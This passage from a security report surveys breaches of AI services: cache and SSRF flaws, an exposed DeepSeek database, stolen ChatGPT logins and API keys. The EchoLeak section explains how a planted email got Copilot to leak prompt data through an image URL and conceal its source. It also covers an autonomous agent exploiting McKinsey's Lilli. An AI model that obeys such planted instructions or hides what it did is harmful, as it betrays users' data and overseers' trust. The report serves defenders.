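OpenAI answered Nagli's email within eight minutes and had a fix in place after 97 minutes. The fix stopped the cache from storing responses for addresses that matched a certain pattern. Another researcher, Ayoub Fathi, got around it by changing the address slightly. Like PandasAI's code filter, the first fix blocked only the attacks its developers had anticipated. Arghire's *OpenAI Patches Account Takeover Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT* reports that Fathi's method worked on all of ChatGPT's programming interfaces and could reveal whole conversations. Fathi then worked with OpenAI on a complete fix. Neither researcher received a bounty, because OpenAI did not yet have a bounty programme.

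### An email that made Copilot disclose data

The language model played no part in either of those faults, but it was essential to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot searches an employee's email, files and chats to answer questions. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how the flaw was found by researchers at Aim Security, which sells filters against such attacks.

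The attack began with an ordinary-looking email from outside the company. Its instructions seemed addressed to the employee and never mentioned an AI assistant, so Microsoft's detector for planted instructions let it through. The long email covered many office topics, such as onboarding and leave, which made Copilot's search more likely to select it. When the employee later asked Copilot about one of these topics, Copilot added the email to its prompt alongside internal documents.

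Copilot then followed the planted instructions. It wrote the most sensitive information from the prompt into the web address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's software normally removed external links from answers, but it missed one link format. Browsers load images automatically, so displaying the answer sent the address, and the information in it, over the network.

Microsoft still allowed the browser to load images only from approved sites, which did not include the attacker's server. But the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches web addresses on a user's behalf. The researchers routed the image request through this service to their server. They also instructed Copilot not to mention the email in its answer.

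Researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim need not open the email or follow a link, though the victim still has to ask Copilot a question that brings up the email (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). The attacker could obtain only what was in the prompt at that moment, which according to Ravia meant the conversation so far, the documents Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. This is less than everything the employee could read, but the attacker's instructions selected the most valuable part of it.

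One of Aim's founders told Fortune (2025) that the company's researchers had spent about three months on reverse engineering. They reported the flaw in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, the first repairs came in April, and Microsoft installed the full fix on its own servers in May. Aim and Microsoft published the details on 11 June. None of these accounts mentions a bounty.

Microsoft said it had fixed the problem before any customer was affected. Outsiders cannot check this, and victims would have had little to report because a successful attack looked like a broken image. Microsoft could search its own records for requests of this kind, so its statement is better evidence than a lack of complaints. Reddy and Gujral's study does not independently confirm the statement, because it takes both the technical details and the finding of no misuse largely from Aim and press coverage.

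The novelty of the attack is also disputed. The programmer Simon Willison described it as an extended variant of thefts already seen in a dozen products. These thefts rely on a combination of private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out, which Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta". Ravia answers that earlier attacks either required the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious source or tightly limited what an attacker could take.

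Removing any one of the three parts of Willison's combination stops the theft, which helps to sort the possible defences. Reddy and Gujral suggest tagging text from outside the company so that the model won't follow instructions in it. The experiments on role confusion described earlier cast doubt on this, since models responded more to the style of a passage than to its tags. Reddy and Gujral also propose stricter limits on where a displayed answer may send requests. A browser enforces those limits whatever the model has written, but data can still escape if an approved site forwards it. Finding every such route is difficult, and Check Point Research later found a hidden outbound channel in the environment where ChatGPT runs code.

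### A custom GPT that could reach cloud credentials

In EchoLeak, the Teams service fetched an address that the attacker had chosen. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* describes OpenAI's servers doing something similar. Users can build custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT for a particular purpose, and connect them to outside services by entering the services' web addresses. While building one, security engineer Jacob Krut noticed that OpenAI did not check these addresses properly.

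Krut used this to carry out a server-side request forgery, directing OpenAI's server to a service inside Microsoft's Azure cloud that gives each machine its settings and credentials. Outsiders cannot reach this service, but it accepts requests from the machine itself. Visitors to the Ollama decoys had tried to reach the same type of service. Krut's forgery gave access to a token that OpenAI's server uses to identify itself to the rest of Azure.

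A thief with that token could have done whatever OpenAI allowed the server to do. SecurityWeek does not report what those permissions were, so "access to the underlying infrastructure" could mean anything from reading a few settings to controlling other machines. Krut reported the flaw through OpenAI's bounty programme. OpenAI rated it high severity and, according to Krut, fixed it quickly. SecurityWeek could not establish whether he was paid.

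The attack used a dangerous address in a settings form and did not depend on any fault in the model's behaviour. The usual protection is to check where an address leads before contacting it and to block the application's access to the credentials service.

### Databases without a login

Krut needed an error in the code to reach OpenAI's internal systems, but anyone could connect directly to a database at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Wiz began examining the company's public addresses in January 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 model had attracted worldwide attention. The researchers found about 30 subdomains, most of them harmless, then checked for services on less common ports. Within minutes they found a ClickHouse database, a type often used for logs, that required no password.

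One table contained more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January. They included conversations in plain text, API keys and details of internal services. A visitor could run any database command and, depending on the settings, might also have been able to read files on the server. One request can produce many log entries, so the table may have covered fewer than a million users or conversations. The database may have become reachable before or after 6 January.

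Wiz says it only listed what was there, so it did not test whether it could access files. The researchers had no contact at DeepSeek and, according to Engadget's *Security researchers found a big hole in DeepSeek's security*, wrote to every email address and LinkedIn profile they could find. DeepSeek closed the database within 30 minutes.

There is no evidence that anyone else had found the exposed DeepSeek data, but Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak thought others probably had. HotHardware's *DeepSeek AI Stumbles As Sensitive User Data Is Exposed To The Web* quotes him as telling Reuters that it had been very easy to find. His reasoning fits the decoy studies, in which automated visitors constantly searched for open services. Only DeepSeek's connection records could confirm whether anyone else had reached the data.

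CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes an attack by an autonomous AI agent in February 2026 on Lilli, the consulting firm's internal assistant. Lilli answers consultants' questions from a large collection of company research. The attack exploited missing login checks and a coding error. CodeWall sells security tests by such agents, so the article is also an advertisement.

The agent found public documentation for more than 200 of Lilli's API endpoints, 22 of which required no login. One of the 22 saved users' searches in a database. Its developers had used parameterised queries for the values in each search to prevent SQL injection, but the program copied the field names, which the visitor also supplied, straight into the database command. Scanners usually overlook field names and test only the values. The database's error messages contained parts of the failed commands,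 and the agent used them to work out a command that succeeded after 15 attempts.

CodeWall says that within two hours its agent could read and change the whole production database. It says this exposed 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and 95 sets of instructions and settings for Lilli's models. The instructions may have been the most important item, because an attacker could have changed them to alter the advice Lilli gave to every consultant, without touching the program's code.

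McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed the flaw within hours. An investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else had accessed client data.

These two accounts can both be true. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, points out that CodeWall does not distinguish between the data its agent could have reached and the data it opened or copied. An agent can get the number of rows in a database table without seeing their contents, so the totals may be counts of this kind. McKinsey's statement covers only client data and does not address CodeWall's claim that the agent read individual employees' search histories.

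CodeWall's figure of 46.5 million messages is hard to reconcile with its statement that Lilli processes more than 500,000 prompts a month. With one answer to each prompt, that makes about a million messages a month, so 46.5 million would take almost four years to accumulate. McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023, less than four years before the attack. The monthly figure may be too low, or the table may include messages that no person wrote or read, such as the intermediate steps of an agent. If it does include them, consultants exchanged fewer than 46.5 million messages with Lilli.

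Kiledjian also doubts the two-hour claim, because extracting data through this sort of flaw is usually slow. He disputes CodeWall's claim that changing the instructions would leave no trace, since a change would leave one if the owner logs changes to the database. He still considers the flaw credible, and McKinsey's quick repair supports this view. CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March, and by the next day the firm had closed the open addresses and taken the documentation offline.

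Accounts differ on whether CodeWall had permission to test Lilli. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that he considered McKinsey's public disclosure policy explicit authorisation. DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (2026) likewise treats the test as part of McKinsey's programme on HackerOne. Kiledjian found no confirmation that the programme covered Lilli's production systems, and argues that a disclosure policy does not by itself allow a stranger to explore a live database.

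### Credentials stolen from OpenAI's code

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes a theft by criminals rather than researchers. TanStack is a collection of open-source components for building web applications. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that a group called TeamPCP released 84 malicious files across 42 TanStack packages on 11 May 2026. Developers who installed these packages infected their computers.

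The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* explains that the group's code took over the machine that builds TanStack's releases while a build was running. This let the group publish malicious packages through TanStack's genuine release system without stealing a developer's password.

Two OpenAI employees' devices were among those infected. The malware used the employees' access to copy a limited set of credentials from some of the company's internal code repositories. Unlike malware that steals a customer's logins, malware on a developer's computer can reach the secrets a company uses to build and release its products. These repositories held signing certificates for OpenAI's apps. Operating systems use such certificates to check who made a program, so a thief could try to pass off malware as a ChatGPT app.

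OpenAI isolated the devices, ended the employees' sessions and replaced the credentials in all the affected repositories. It found no sign that anyone had used the stolen credentials, reached customer data or altered its software. Cancelling the old Mac certificate at once could have caused Apple's security checks to block genuine copies of OpenAI's apps, so the company gave users until 12 June, a month after the attack, to update their apps before it cancelled the certificate. In the meantime, it arranged for Apple's approval system to refuse new software signed with the old certificate.

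OpenAI was already introducing protections after an earlier attack on another open-source package, Axios, but they had not reached these two devices. One protection blocks packages published too recently. This works if somebody discovers the malicious version during the waiting period, but it can also delay urgent security updates. Another checks where a package comes from, which alone might not have helped here because the packages came from the expected place.

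### How many cases depended on a language model

The table gives the time to fix from the first report to the company, where there was one.

| Case | Cause | What an outsider could reach | Evidence of misuse | Time to fix | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT leak, March 2023 | Fault in a caching library, set off by OpenAI's own change | Chat titles; payment details of up to 1.2% of active Plus subscribers | Some users saw other people's data by accident | Under a day, mostly offline | None; users noticed the leak |
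| ChatGPT account takeover, March 2023 | Cache stored private replies | Access tokens and conversations | None reported | 97 minutes for a first, incomplete fix | None; no programme yet |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Database without a login | Over a million log entries, with chats and keys | None known | 30 minutes | None reported |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Indirect prompt injection and gaps in two web protections | Whatever was in Copilot's prompt | None, according to Microsoft | About four months | None reported |
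| Custom GPTs, 2025 | Unchecked web address | Token for OpenAI's cloud systems | None reported | "Quickly" | Unknown |
| Lilli, 2026 | Missing logins and SQL injection | Production database, including the model's instructions | None found for client data | One day | None reported |
| OpenAI staff devices, May 2026 | Malicious open-source package | Credentials and signing certificates | Theft confirmed, later use not found | A month for the Mac certificate | Not applicable |

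Of the seven attacks or leaks, only EchoLeak needed a weakness specific to language models, and the other six could have happened to an online shop. EchoLeak's planted instructions would also have achieved little without two ordinary web security problems, the overlooked type of link and the Teams service.

A stricter count would be based on the damage as well as the method of entry. Lilli's flaw was an old one, but it allowed an attacker to rewrite the instructions behind the advice given to every employee, which would not have been possible in an ordinary document store. DeepSeek's log was sensitive because people confide in chatbots. OpenAI let the public enter web addresses in Custom GPTs so that the model could use outside services. In these cases, the language model increased the potential damage or was the reason for the vulnerable feature, but the repair was familiar to any web developer.

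The repair times also have a practical explanation. Each company ran the faulty service itself and could correct it for everyone at once, while a fix for LMCache or llama.cpp helps only the operators who install it. Closing a port or blocking an address takes minutes. EchoLeak took months, probably because Microsoft had to close several routes without preventing Copilot from reading email. Quick repairs can also have drawbacks, as the first repair to ChatGPT's cache showed.

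### Why these incidents became public

Seven cases cannot show how often each kind of attack happens, and more published cases would not fix this, because researchers choose targets that will attract attention. Wiz looked at DeepSeek when the company was in the news, and CodeWall instructed its model to look for high-profile organisations with public disclosure policies. McKinsey's policy therefore helped make it a target, and CodeWall would have passed over a firm with equally weak software but no such policy.

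Companies influence what is published about incidents. Price says that McKinsey's staff proofread and amended CodeWall's article before agreeing on a publication date. This may have made the article more accurate, but readers cannot tell what the firm removed. Other reports are never published in full. Uzonyi (2026), in *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT*, says that OpenAI paid him $2,000 for a report about data passing between users but had not approved publication of the details. There is no other account of the case, and he acknowledges in his title that leaked data can be hard to distinguish from text that a model has made up.

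Published reports also make companies seem faster at fixing flaws than they are. Researchers generally wait for a fix before they publish, so slow repairs become public late or not at all. Suppose ten companies receive similar reports. Six fix the flaw within a day and allow publication, while four take a year and refuse. Anyone who reads only the published accounts will conclude that companies fix such flaws within a day.

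Evidence of misuse is scarce for a related reason. Researchers who break in publish their findings, but thieves have every reason to keep quiet, and their victims may not notice. The theft of OpenAI's credentials came to light during a large attack on open-source software that many people were already investigating. A theft from a single company would have been less likely to reach the press.

Public collections of incidents have the same biases. The AI Incident Database, which gathers reports of harm involving AI, has an entry on Lilli that lists CodeWall's own article as its source. Counts of the database's entries by type of attack therefore partly reflect what security companies chose to publicise. OpenAI appears in four of the seven cases here, but it runs the best-known chatbot, which attracts researchers, and it published its own accounts of two of the four incidents. The number of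 cases is therefore not evidence that its security is worse than its competitors'.

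## Counts of stolen ChatGPT logins

Anyone with a stolen login can read the owner's ChatGPT conversations without exploiting a flaw in OpenAI's systems. Security companies have counted stolen ChatGPT logins since 2023, and their totals range from about 100,000 to more than three million. The companies counted different things, and most did not establish how many of the logins still worked.

### From an infected computer to a log for sale

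An infostealer usually arrives with something the victim chose to open. Suppose the travel agency's clerk downloads a pirated game at home, and the installer contains an infostealer. The malware runs with the clerk's permissions, so it can open the files where the browser stores passwords and cookies. Browsers encrypt this data but must be able to decrypt it for the clerk, and malware on the same machine can often decrypt it too. Google strengthened Chrome's encryption in 2024, but infostealer developers quickly found ways around it, according to Okta, a company that sells login systems.

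The malware also collects session tokens, autofill data, settings files and cryptocurrency wallets, and sends everything to its operator. The operator stores the data from each machine as a "log", usually a folder of text files. Developers rent the malware to criminals, who often use separate teams to spread it, according to KELA's *No, OpenAI Wasn't Breached* (2025). The renters then sell the logs individually, in bulk or by subscription, and give some away to attract customers.

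This can happen without anyone targeting the clerk. Buyers search finished logs for the websites they want, so one buyer may take the clerk's ChatGPT login and another the clerk's bank details. Some recent malware, however, looks specifically for AI tools. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports that Aoki can take keys and tokens from several coding assistants, and *Warden Stealer* (Krejsa and Rubín) describes another program that seeks out the data of AI agents.

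### Why a stolen session gets past the second factor

With two-factor login, the clerk enters a password and then a code from a phone. The server checks both only once, before it issues the session token. A thief who loads a copy of that token into another browser is therefore logged in as the clerk without seeing the login page. A service may flag an account as suspicious if it is used in Lisbon and Jakarta within minutes, so criminals use browsers that can route the connection through a computer near the victim.

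A saved password is less useful against such an account because the thief still needs the code. But the password can work for years if the clerk never changes it, while a token works only until it expires or the service cancels it. Antipov (2026) notes in *ChatGPT стал корпоративной утечкой*, a Russian news report on stolen company logins, that changing the password does not always cancel the token.

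### Group-IB's counts from 2023

Group-IB (2023), a Singapore company that sells monitoring of criminal markets, found 101,134 infected devices with saved ChatGPT logins in logs traded between June 2022 and May 2023. The Raccoon malware accounted for 78,348 of them (77%), according to Dark Reading's *100K+ Infected Devices Leak ChatGPT Accounts to the Dark Web*. The monthly count rose from 2,766 in December 2022 to 26,802 in May 2023. ChatGPT opened to the public only in November 2022, as The Decoder noted, so the year of data covers little more than six months of the service.

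Group-IB later reported about 225,000 cases between January and October 2023. SC Media gives the division: just under 96,000 infected devices from January to May and more than 130,000 from June to October. The first five months of 2023 are therefore in both counts. Adding the two totals gives about 326,000, which includes those months twice. For the whole period from June 2022 to October 2023, the sum should be

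101,134 + 225,000 − 96,000 ≈ 230,000.

Even that may be too high, since a seller can offer an old log again and a device can catch a second infection.

Infostealers take every login they find, so the count would have grown with ChatGPT's popularity even if the number of infected computers had stayed the same. The rise therefore does not show that ChatGPT became easier to attack.

### Devices, accounts and records

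Later totals are much larger. KELA collected more than three million compromised accounts belonging to OpenAI users in 2024. SOCRadar's *The AI Agent Credential Crisis* (2026) reports over 3.1 million stolen records tied to OpenAI for 2025. For the same year, IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) reports just over 300,000 ChatGPT credentials for sale, and SpyCloud's *2026 Identity Exposure Report* (2026) counts 6.2 million credentials and login cookies for AI tools of all kinds. All four companies sell protection against stolen logins or related services.

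| Source | Period | Unit | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-IB | June 2022 to May 2023 | Infected devices with ChatGPT logins | 101,134 |
| Group-IB | January to October 2023 | Infected devices with ChatGPT logins | About 225,000 |
| KELA | 2024 | Accounts of OpenAI users | Over 3 million |
| SOCRadar | 2025 | Records tied to OpenAI | Over 3.1 million |
| IBM | 2025 | ChatGPT credentials for sale | Over 300,000 |
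| SpyCloud | 2025 | Credentials and login cookies for all AI tools | 6.2 million |

The count depends heavily on whether the unit is devices, accounts or records. Suppose the clerk has saved the logins for two ChatGPT accounts in each of two browsers on one computer. That is one device, two accounts and four records. If three sellers offer the same log and nobody removes the duplicates, the four records become twelve.

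SOCRadar's records for OpenAI and the next three platforms add up to almost 3.6 million, but its quarterly figures range from 553,000 to 953,000, so the total for the year cannot exceed about 3.3 million. The two sets must use different units or rules for duplicates. SOCRadar's records also mix ChatGPT users with programmers who have accounts for OpenAI's paid interface, because both log in through the same domain.

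Each company also sees only the logs it collects. KELA found about 3.9 million infected machines in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Track 2.9 Billion Compromised Credentials*, while SpyCloud counted 13.2 million infections that year. Police action also affects the supply of logs. In May 2025 an international operation seized thousands of domains that controlled Lumma, then the most widely used infostealer. SOCRadar's quarterly count fell by 42% between the first quarter and the third, then regained most of that by the end of the year. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* puts infections across all services at 7.4 million for the first half of 2026, up 27% on the previous period.

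Old data inflates the totals further. SpyCloud sampled the password lists that criminals circulate and found that 51% of the records were already in earlier infostealer logs. One well-known list overlapped with those logs by 60% to 80% and contained signs of invented logins. IBM found that none of the 300,000 credentials it saw for sale still worked, and that they matched infections and leaks from 2024 and before. IBM (2026) left this out of its press release, which presents the 300,000 as a sign that AI platforms have reached the same level of risk as other business software.

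SOCRadar published another study in September 2026, this time about employers. From more than a million records, it selected 482 large companies to examine and found OpenAI logins or sessions at 358 of them. The 5,434 records for these companies belonged to only about 1,500 work email addresses. Antipov stresses that the sample does not show what share of all companies is affected. SOCRadar attributes OpenAI's large share to the number of people who use ChatGPT, including employees who open accounts without telling their employer.

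### One data set from August 2026

Okta's figures are easier to interpret than the yearly totals because Okta examined a single data set in more detail. On 2 August 2026 somebody released a free batch of logs on Telegram, with one folder for each of 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta's researchers searched the folders for login tokens.

Okta reports finding 2,937 encrypted login tokens. OpenAI had set most of them, but Okta does not say exactly how many. A thief cannot read an encrypted token but can still use it, just as a visitor can use a key card without knowing what is stored on it.

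On the day of the release, 1,843 tokens had not expired. This figure includes unencrypted tokens and tokens from other services, so it is not a count of open ChatGPT sessions. If the 1,843 come from the 2,937 encrypted tokens and another 555 that Okta linked to AI logins, about 53% were unexpired. Okta separately lists 561 Anthropic tokens from 404 machines, and 164 of those tokens (29%) were unexpired.

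An unexpired token may still fail, because the service can cancel it early, for example when the user logs out. Only OpenAI can decrypt its tokens, so Okta probably took the expiry dates from the browsers' cookie files, where they specify when the browser will discard each token. Okta did not report testing whether the tokens worked.

Okta also concludes that most of the infected machines held AI-related session tokens. That conclusion seems to depend on counting Google's tokens, which were on 4,144 machines, or 71%. Those tokens open every Google service, and many owners may have used them only for email. Anthropic's tokens were on 7% of the machines.

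### From a saved login to a break-in

Reports about stolen logins often mix up four events that need different evidence.

| Event | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| Malware copied a saved login | The login is in an infostealer log |
| The login still works | The service accepts it |
| Somebody entered the account | The service's records show use by someone other than the owner |
| Somebody broke into the provider | There are traces of an intrusion in the provider's own systems |

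Most counts cover only stolen logins, not the accounts that someone then broke into. Trying a stranger's password is usually illegal, so outside researchers have to infer the number of break-ins. IBM's count of 300,000 credentials shows how large the gap between the two numbers can be.

The first headlines skipped several of these steps. Ahmed's *Over 100k ChatGPT accounts stolen in dark web hacker attack* counted Group-IB's infected devices as accounts and described a year of separate infections as a single attack, although the article itself mentions the malware. Maddison's *OpenAI says it's your fault your ChatGPT account got breached* likewise assumed that someone had already logged in to the accounts. Group-IB had encouraged this reading by using the phrase "compromised ChatGPT accounts" in its title.

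OpenAI replied that the findings resulted from "commodity malware on people's devices and not an OpenAI breach", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI Responds to ChatGPT User Account Credentials Found on Dark Web*. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying this, but Group-IB's evidence supports it, because the logins came from logs that also held the victims' passwords for other sites. OpenAI's reply did not include the number of accounts thieves had entered, and the company said it was still investigating those accounts.

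The clearest evidence that thieves do enter AI accounts this way concerns Claude. In August 2026 Anthropic told affected customers that someone was stealing login sessions with common infostealers and then using up the customers' paid allowance. According to Notebookcheck, the allowance seemed to refill and drain while the owner had not opened Claude, which revealed the theft. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Anthropic ended the stolen sessions, removed saved payment cards and refunded unauthorised charges. One customer traced the infection to a pirated game. Anthropic could establish the break-ins because it had the usage records, which the companies that count stolen logins lack.

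### The claim of 20 million accounts

On 6 February 2025, a user called "emirking" on the criminal forum BreachForums offered more than 20 million "access codes" for OpenAI accounts. The wording suggested a way around OpenAI's login system, and Malwarebytes' *20 million OpenAI accounts offered for sale* (2025) gave that interpretation the next day. If that had been true, OpenAI itself would have been breached.

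KELA found all 30 logins from the seller's sample in its own collection of infostealer logs. They came from 14 sources and several kinds of malware, with infections dating from October 2023 to July 2024. A sample copied from OpenAI's user database would be very unlikely to show this pattern. OpenAI told SecurityWeek that it had seen no evidence that the case was connected to a compromise of its systems.

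KELA's title is a little stronger than its evidence. Suppose a tenth of the 20 million logins had come from somewhere other than infostealers. A random sample of 30 would miss all of them with a probability of

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04,

so a larger share from another source would be unlikely. But the seller chose the sample, and anyone selling a mixture could have picked the logins that were easiest to show. KELA's text accordingly says only that the majority of the logins were unrelated to a breach.

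The number is still only the seller's claim. It is more than six times the total KELA collected for OpenAI in all of 2024, and emirking had almost no record on the forum to judge the claim by. The post later disappeared. The best explanation is that emirking repackaged old logs and may have exaggerated how many there were.

### What a thief finds in a chat account

ChatGPT keeps conversations by default, so a thief can read months of them at once. The travel agency's clerk may have pasted in complaints with customers' names and passport numbers, or uploaded a contract for a summary. A thief who keeps access to the account can also follow new work. An IBM incident responder quoted in IT Brew's *Infostealers nab 300,000 ChatGPT credentials* (2026) compares this to the long-standing fraud in which criminals lurk in a company's email.

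If the clerk has allowed ChatGPT to search the agency's email or shared files, a thief may also be able to search them through ChatGPT without knowing the password for either. What the thief can reach depends on which services the clerk has connected and what permissions they have. The same login opens Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which programmers often connect to their company's source code.

A thief could alter an account's contents as well as read them. IBM mentions manipulated answers and planted malicious prompts. For example, a thief might change the account's saved instructions so that later answers recommend a fraudulent payment address but look ordinary to the clerk. This would combine account theft with prompt injection.

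These are possibilities and may not apply to every stolen login. SOCRadar did not claim that confidential conversations had leaked from every company in its study. Some buyers may only want free use of a paid subscription and never look at the chat history.

### What account protection leaves open

Group-IB advised users in 2023 to change their passwords regularly and turn on two-factor login. These measures help against a thief who has only a saved password, but a stolen session token bypasses both.

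Passkeys remove the password from the login, so the user has none to type into a fake page. The user's device, or a service that synchronises several devices, holds a secret key and uses it to answer a challenge from the genuine website. But adding an ordinary passkey to an OpenAI account does not disable the other login methods. The user can still select "Try another method", according to OpenAI's help page on passkeys, and a thief with the old password may be able to do the same.

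OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes an optional setting that closes this gap. The setting requires at least two passkeys or physical security keys and disables login by password, email code or text message. It also disables recovery by email or text message, so a thief who controls the victim's email cannot use it to reset the account. Users who lose their keys must enter a recovery key and wait 48 hours, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* help page. Those who also lose their recovery keys may lose the account permanently, because OpenAI's support staff cannot restore it in the usual way.

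The setting is for personal accounts. It is not available for accounts that a company manages through ChatGPT Enterprise, although these may hold the most valuable conversations. Those companies have to set equivalent rules in their own login systems.

Advanced Account Security does not prevent malware from copying a token after the user has logged in. OpenAI therefore shortens the sessions, without stating their new length. The benefit depends on how fast thieves act. Suppose sessions last L days, malware strikes at a random point in a session, and a buyer tries the token d days later. The share of tokens that still work is then

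(L − d) ÷ L, or zero if d is greater than L.

For a buyer who takes a week, this is 77% with 30-day sessions and zero with seven-day sessions. For a buyer who takes six hours, it is 99% with 30-day sessions and 96% with seven-day sessions. Shorter sessions therefore make old logs useless but do little against a quick buyer. SOCRadar says that thieves often use a stolen login within hours.

The setting also sends an alert whenever someone logs in, but a thief who uses a copied token does not log in and so may not trigger it. The list of active sessions can show each session's device, approximate location and login time, according to OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT*. This helps users spot a thief who logged in with a password, but a copied token belongs to the victim's own session, so it may not appear as a separate entry. The list is also unavailable to people who log in through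 their employer's system. Users can log out everywhere, but OpenAI's *How do I log out of all of my devices?* states that this may take up to 30 minutes to reach the other sessions.

Tying the token to one device would address copying more directly. In device-bound sessions, the browser must repeatedly prove that it holds a secret key stored on the original machine, so a copied token fails elsewhere. Chrome has supported this on Windows since version 145, released in March 2026, but each website must also add support. Malware still running on the victim's computer could misuse the session from there.

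Antivirus software helps keep the malware out, but not reliably. SpyCloud found antivirus software or a more advanced equivalent on 40% of infected machines. That figure leaves out the infections that the software blocked, so it does not measure how often the software fails.

If a victim changes their ChatGPT password while the infostealer is still running, it can copy the new one. Anthropic therefore told its customers to remove the malware first, then secure the email account they use for Claude and change the passwords saved in their browsers. They should also log out of their other online services and back in, because the malware probably copied those sessions too.

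## Investigations of stolen and resold API keys

A thief with a stolen API key can run a supplier's most expensive models at the owner's cost until somebody cancels the key, though unlike a ChatGPT login, it usually gives no access to chat history. Security researchers call this unauthorised use LLMjacking. Their investigations since 2024 describe a trade in which some criminals collect keys and others sell access to the models.

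### Why a key is easier to misuse than a login

A travel agency's AI assistant has to answer customers at night, when nobody is there to enter a code from a phone. Its requests to the model supplier therefore seldom require a second authentication factor, so a thief usually needs only the API key to use the agency's account.

Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit against an alleged group of key thieves, describes how programs access OpenAI's models on the company's Azure cloud. A program can identify itself with an API key or with a token from Microsoft's login system, Entra. Keys are the default for most Azure services. Each key is a string of 52 random letters and numbers, so thieves can't guess one and have to find or steal it.

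Theft of an API key is expensive for its owner, who pays for every token the thief uses, whereas a ChatGPT subscriber pays a fixed price. The owner may also have to answer for what the thief generates. Azure, for example, checks prompts and outputs for prohibited content, emails the customer when it confirms abuse, and can suspend a customer who doesn't stop it.

### How keys leak

In the simplest kind of leak, a programmer pastes a key into the code while testing and later uploads the code to GitHub, the largest site for sharing software. Deleting the key from the code afterwards does not help much, because GitHub keeps earlier versions and criminals run programs that search public code for keys.

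GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, scans public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub and emails the author when it finds one. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. Public commits grew by 43% to 1.94 billion, so the number of AI secrets per commit rose by about 27%:

1.81 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 1.27.

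GitGuardian found that leaked secrets of all kinds rose by only 34%, to 28.6 million. This means that the number per commit fell by about 6%. A larger share of the secrets belonged to AI services, probably because more programs used such services.

GitHub's Push Protection blocks uploads that contain a recognisable key, but keys from newer suppliers are more likely to get past it. GitGuardian cites 113,000 leaked DeepSeek keys as an example. Counts of exposed keys do not show how many a thief found or used.

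Many leaked keys stay usable for years. According to daily.dev's *GitGuardian reports an 81% surge of AI service leaks*, the study found that 64% of the valid secrets leaked in 2022 still had not been revoked in 2026. It also found secrets in 3.2% of commits made with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, against 1.5% of commits in general. The tool may not be the cause, since people who use it may also write more programs that need keys.

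A search of public code will not find API keys stored on a company's own server, but an intruder can often read them there, as Liu and colleagues could in most of the applications they broke into.

Thieves can also put malware in software that developers trust. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, the gateway with the coding flaws described earlier, on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, found in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malware stole credentials and spread to Kubernetes clusters.

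The makers of LiteLLM confirmed the attack. They believe it began with Trivy, a security scanner in their automated release process, according to METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a university notice that reproduces their summary. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because it did not rely on the malicious packages.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) puts the first release at 10:39 UTC and the exposure at about 40 minutes. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that PyPI blocked downloads only at 13:38, almost three hours after the release. Integrity360 sells security services, but its timeline fits the discovery better. By its account, FutureSearch noticed the malware at 11:48, 69 minutes after the release, when a coding error made it multiply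 until it crashed a computer.

LiteLLM published a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March, according to its *Security Update* (2026). Anyone who had installed a malicious version also had to replace every key on the machine.

### From a stolen key to a subscription

Sysdig, a cloud security company, published the first description of LLMjacking in 2024. In the attack it described, the attackers broke into a system running an outdated version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, and stole credentials for a cloud account. They then tried to use Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's Bedrock service.

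The researchers traced the requests to a script that tested credentials against ten AI services, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The script sent faulty requests, and the type of error revealed whether the credentials gave access to a model. It also checked whether the account owner was recording prompts. Amazon's ordinary activity log records calls to a model but not their text, which the owner must choose to record separately.

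Thieves can sell access to the models without handing over the keys. They set up a shared proxy, a server that adds a stolen key to each buyer's request and forwards the request to the model provider. The buyer receives the answer but never sees the key, so cannot copy or resell it. When an owner cancels one key, the proxy can switch to another from its pool. Company gateways work in much the same way, but with keys that the company pays for.

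Sysdig's evidence of resale was indirect. Some requests carried the signature of OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program for running a reverse proxy server, but Sysdig did not identify any buyers. It found other copies of the program on the internet but had no evidence linking them to the attack.

Later in 2024, Sysdig saw thieves switch on models that the account owner had never enabled. CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate driving costs to over $100,000/day* reports that Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock on 11 July. Some users wanted free access, and others were getting around bans and sanctions.

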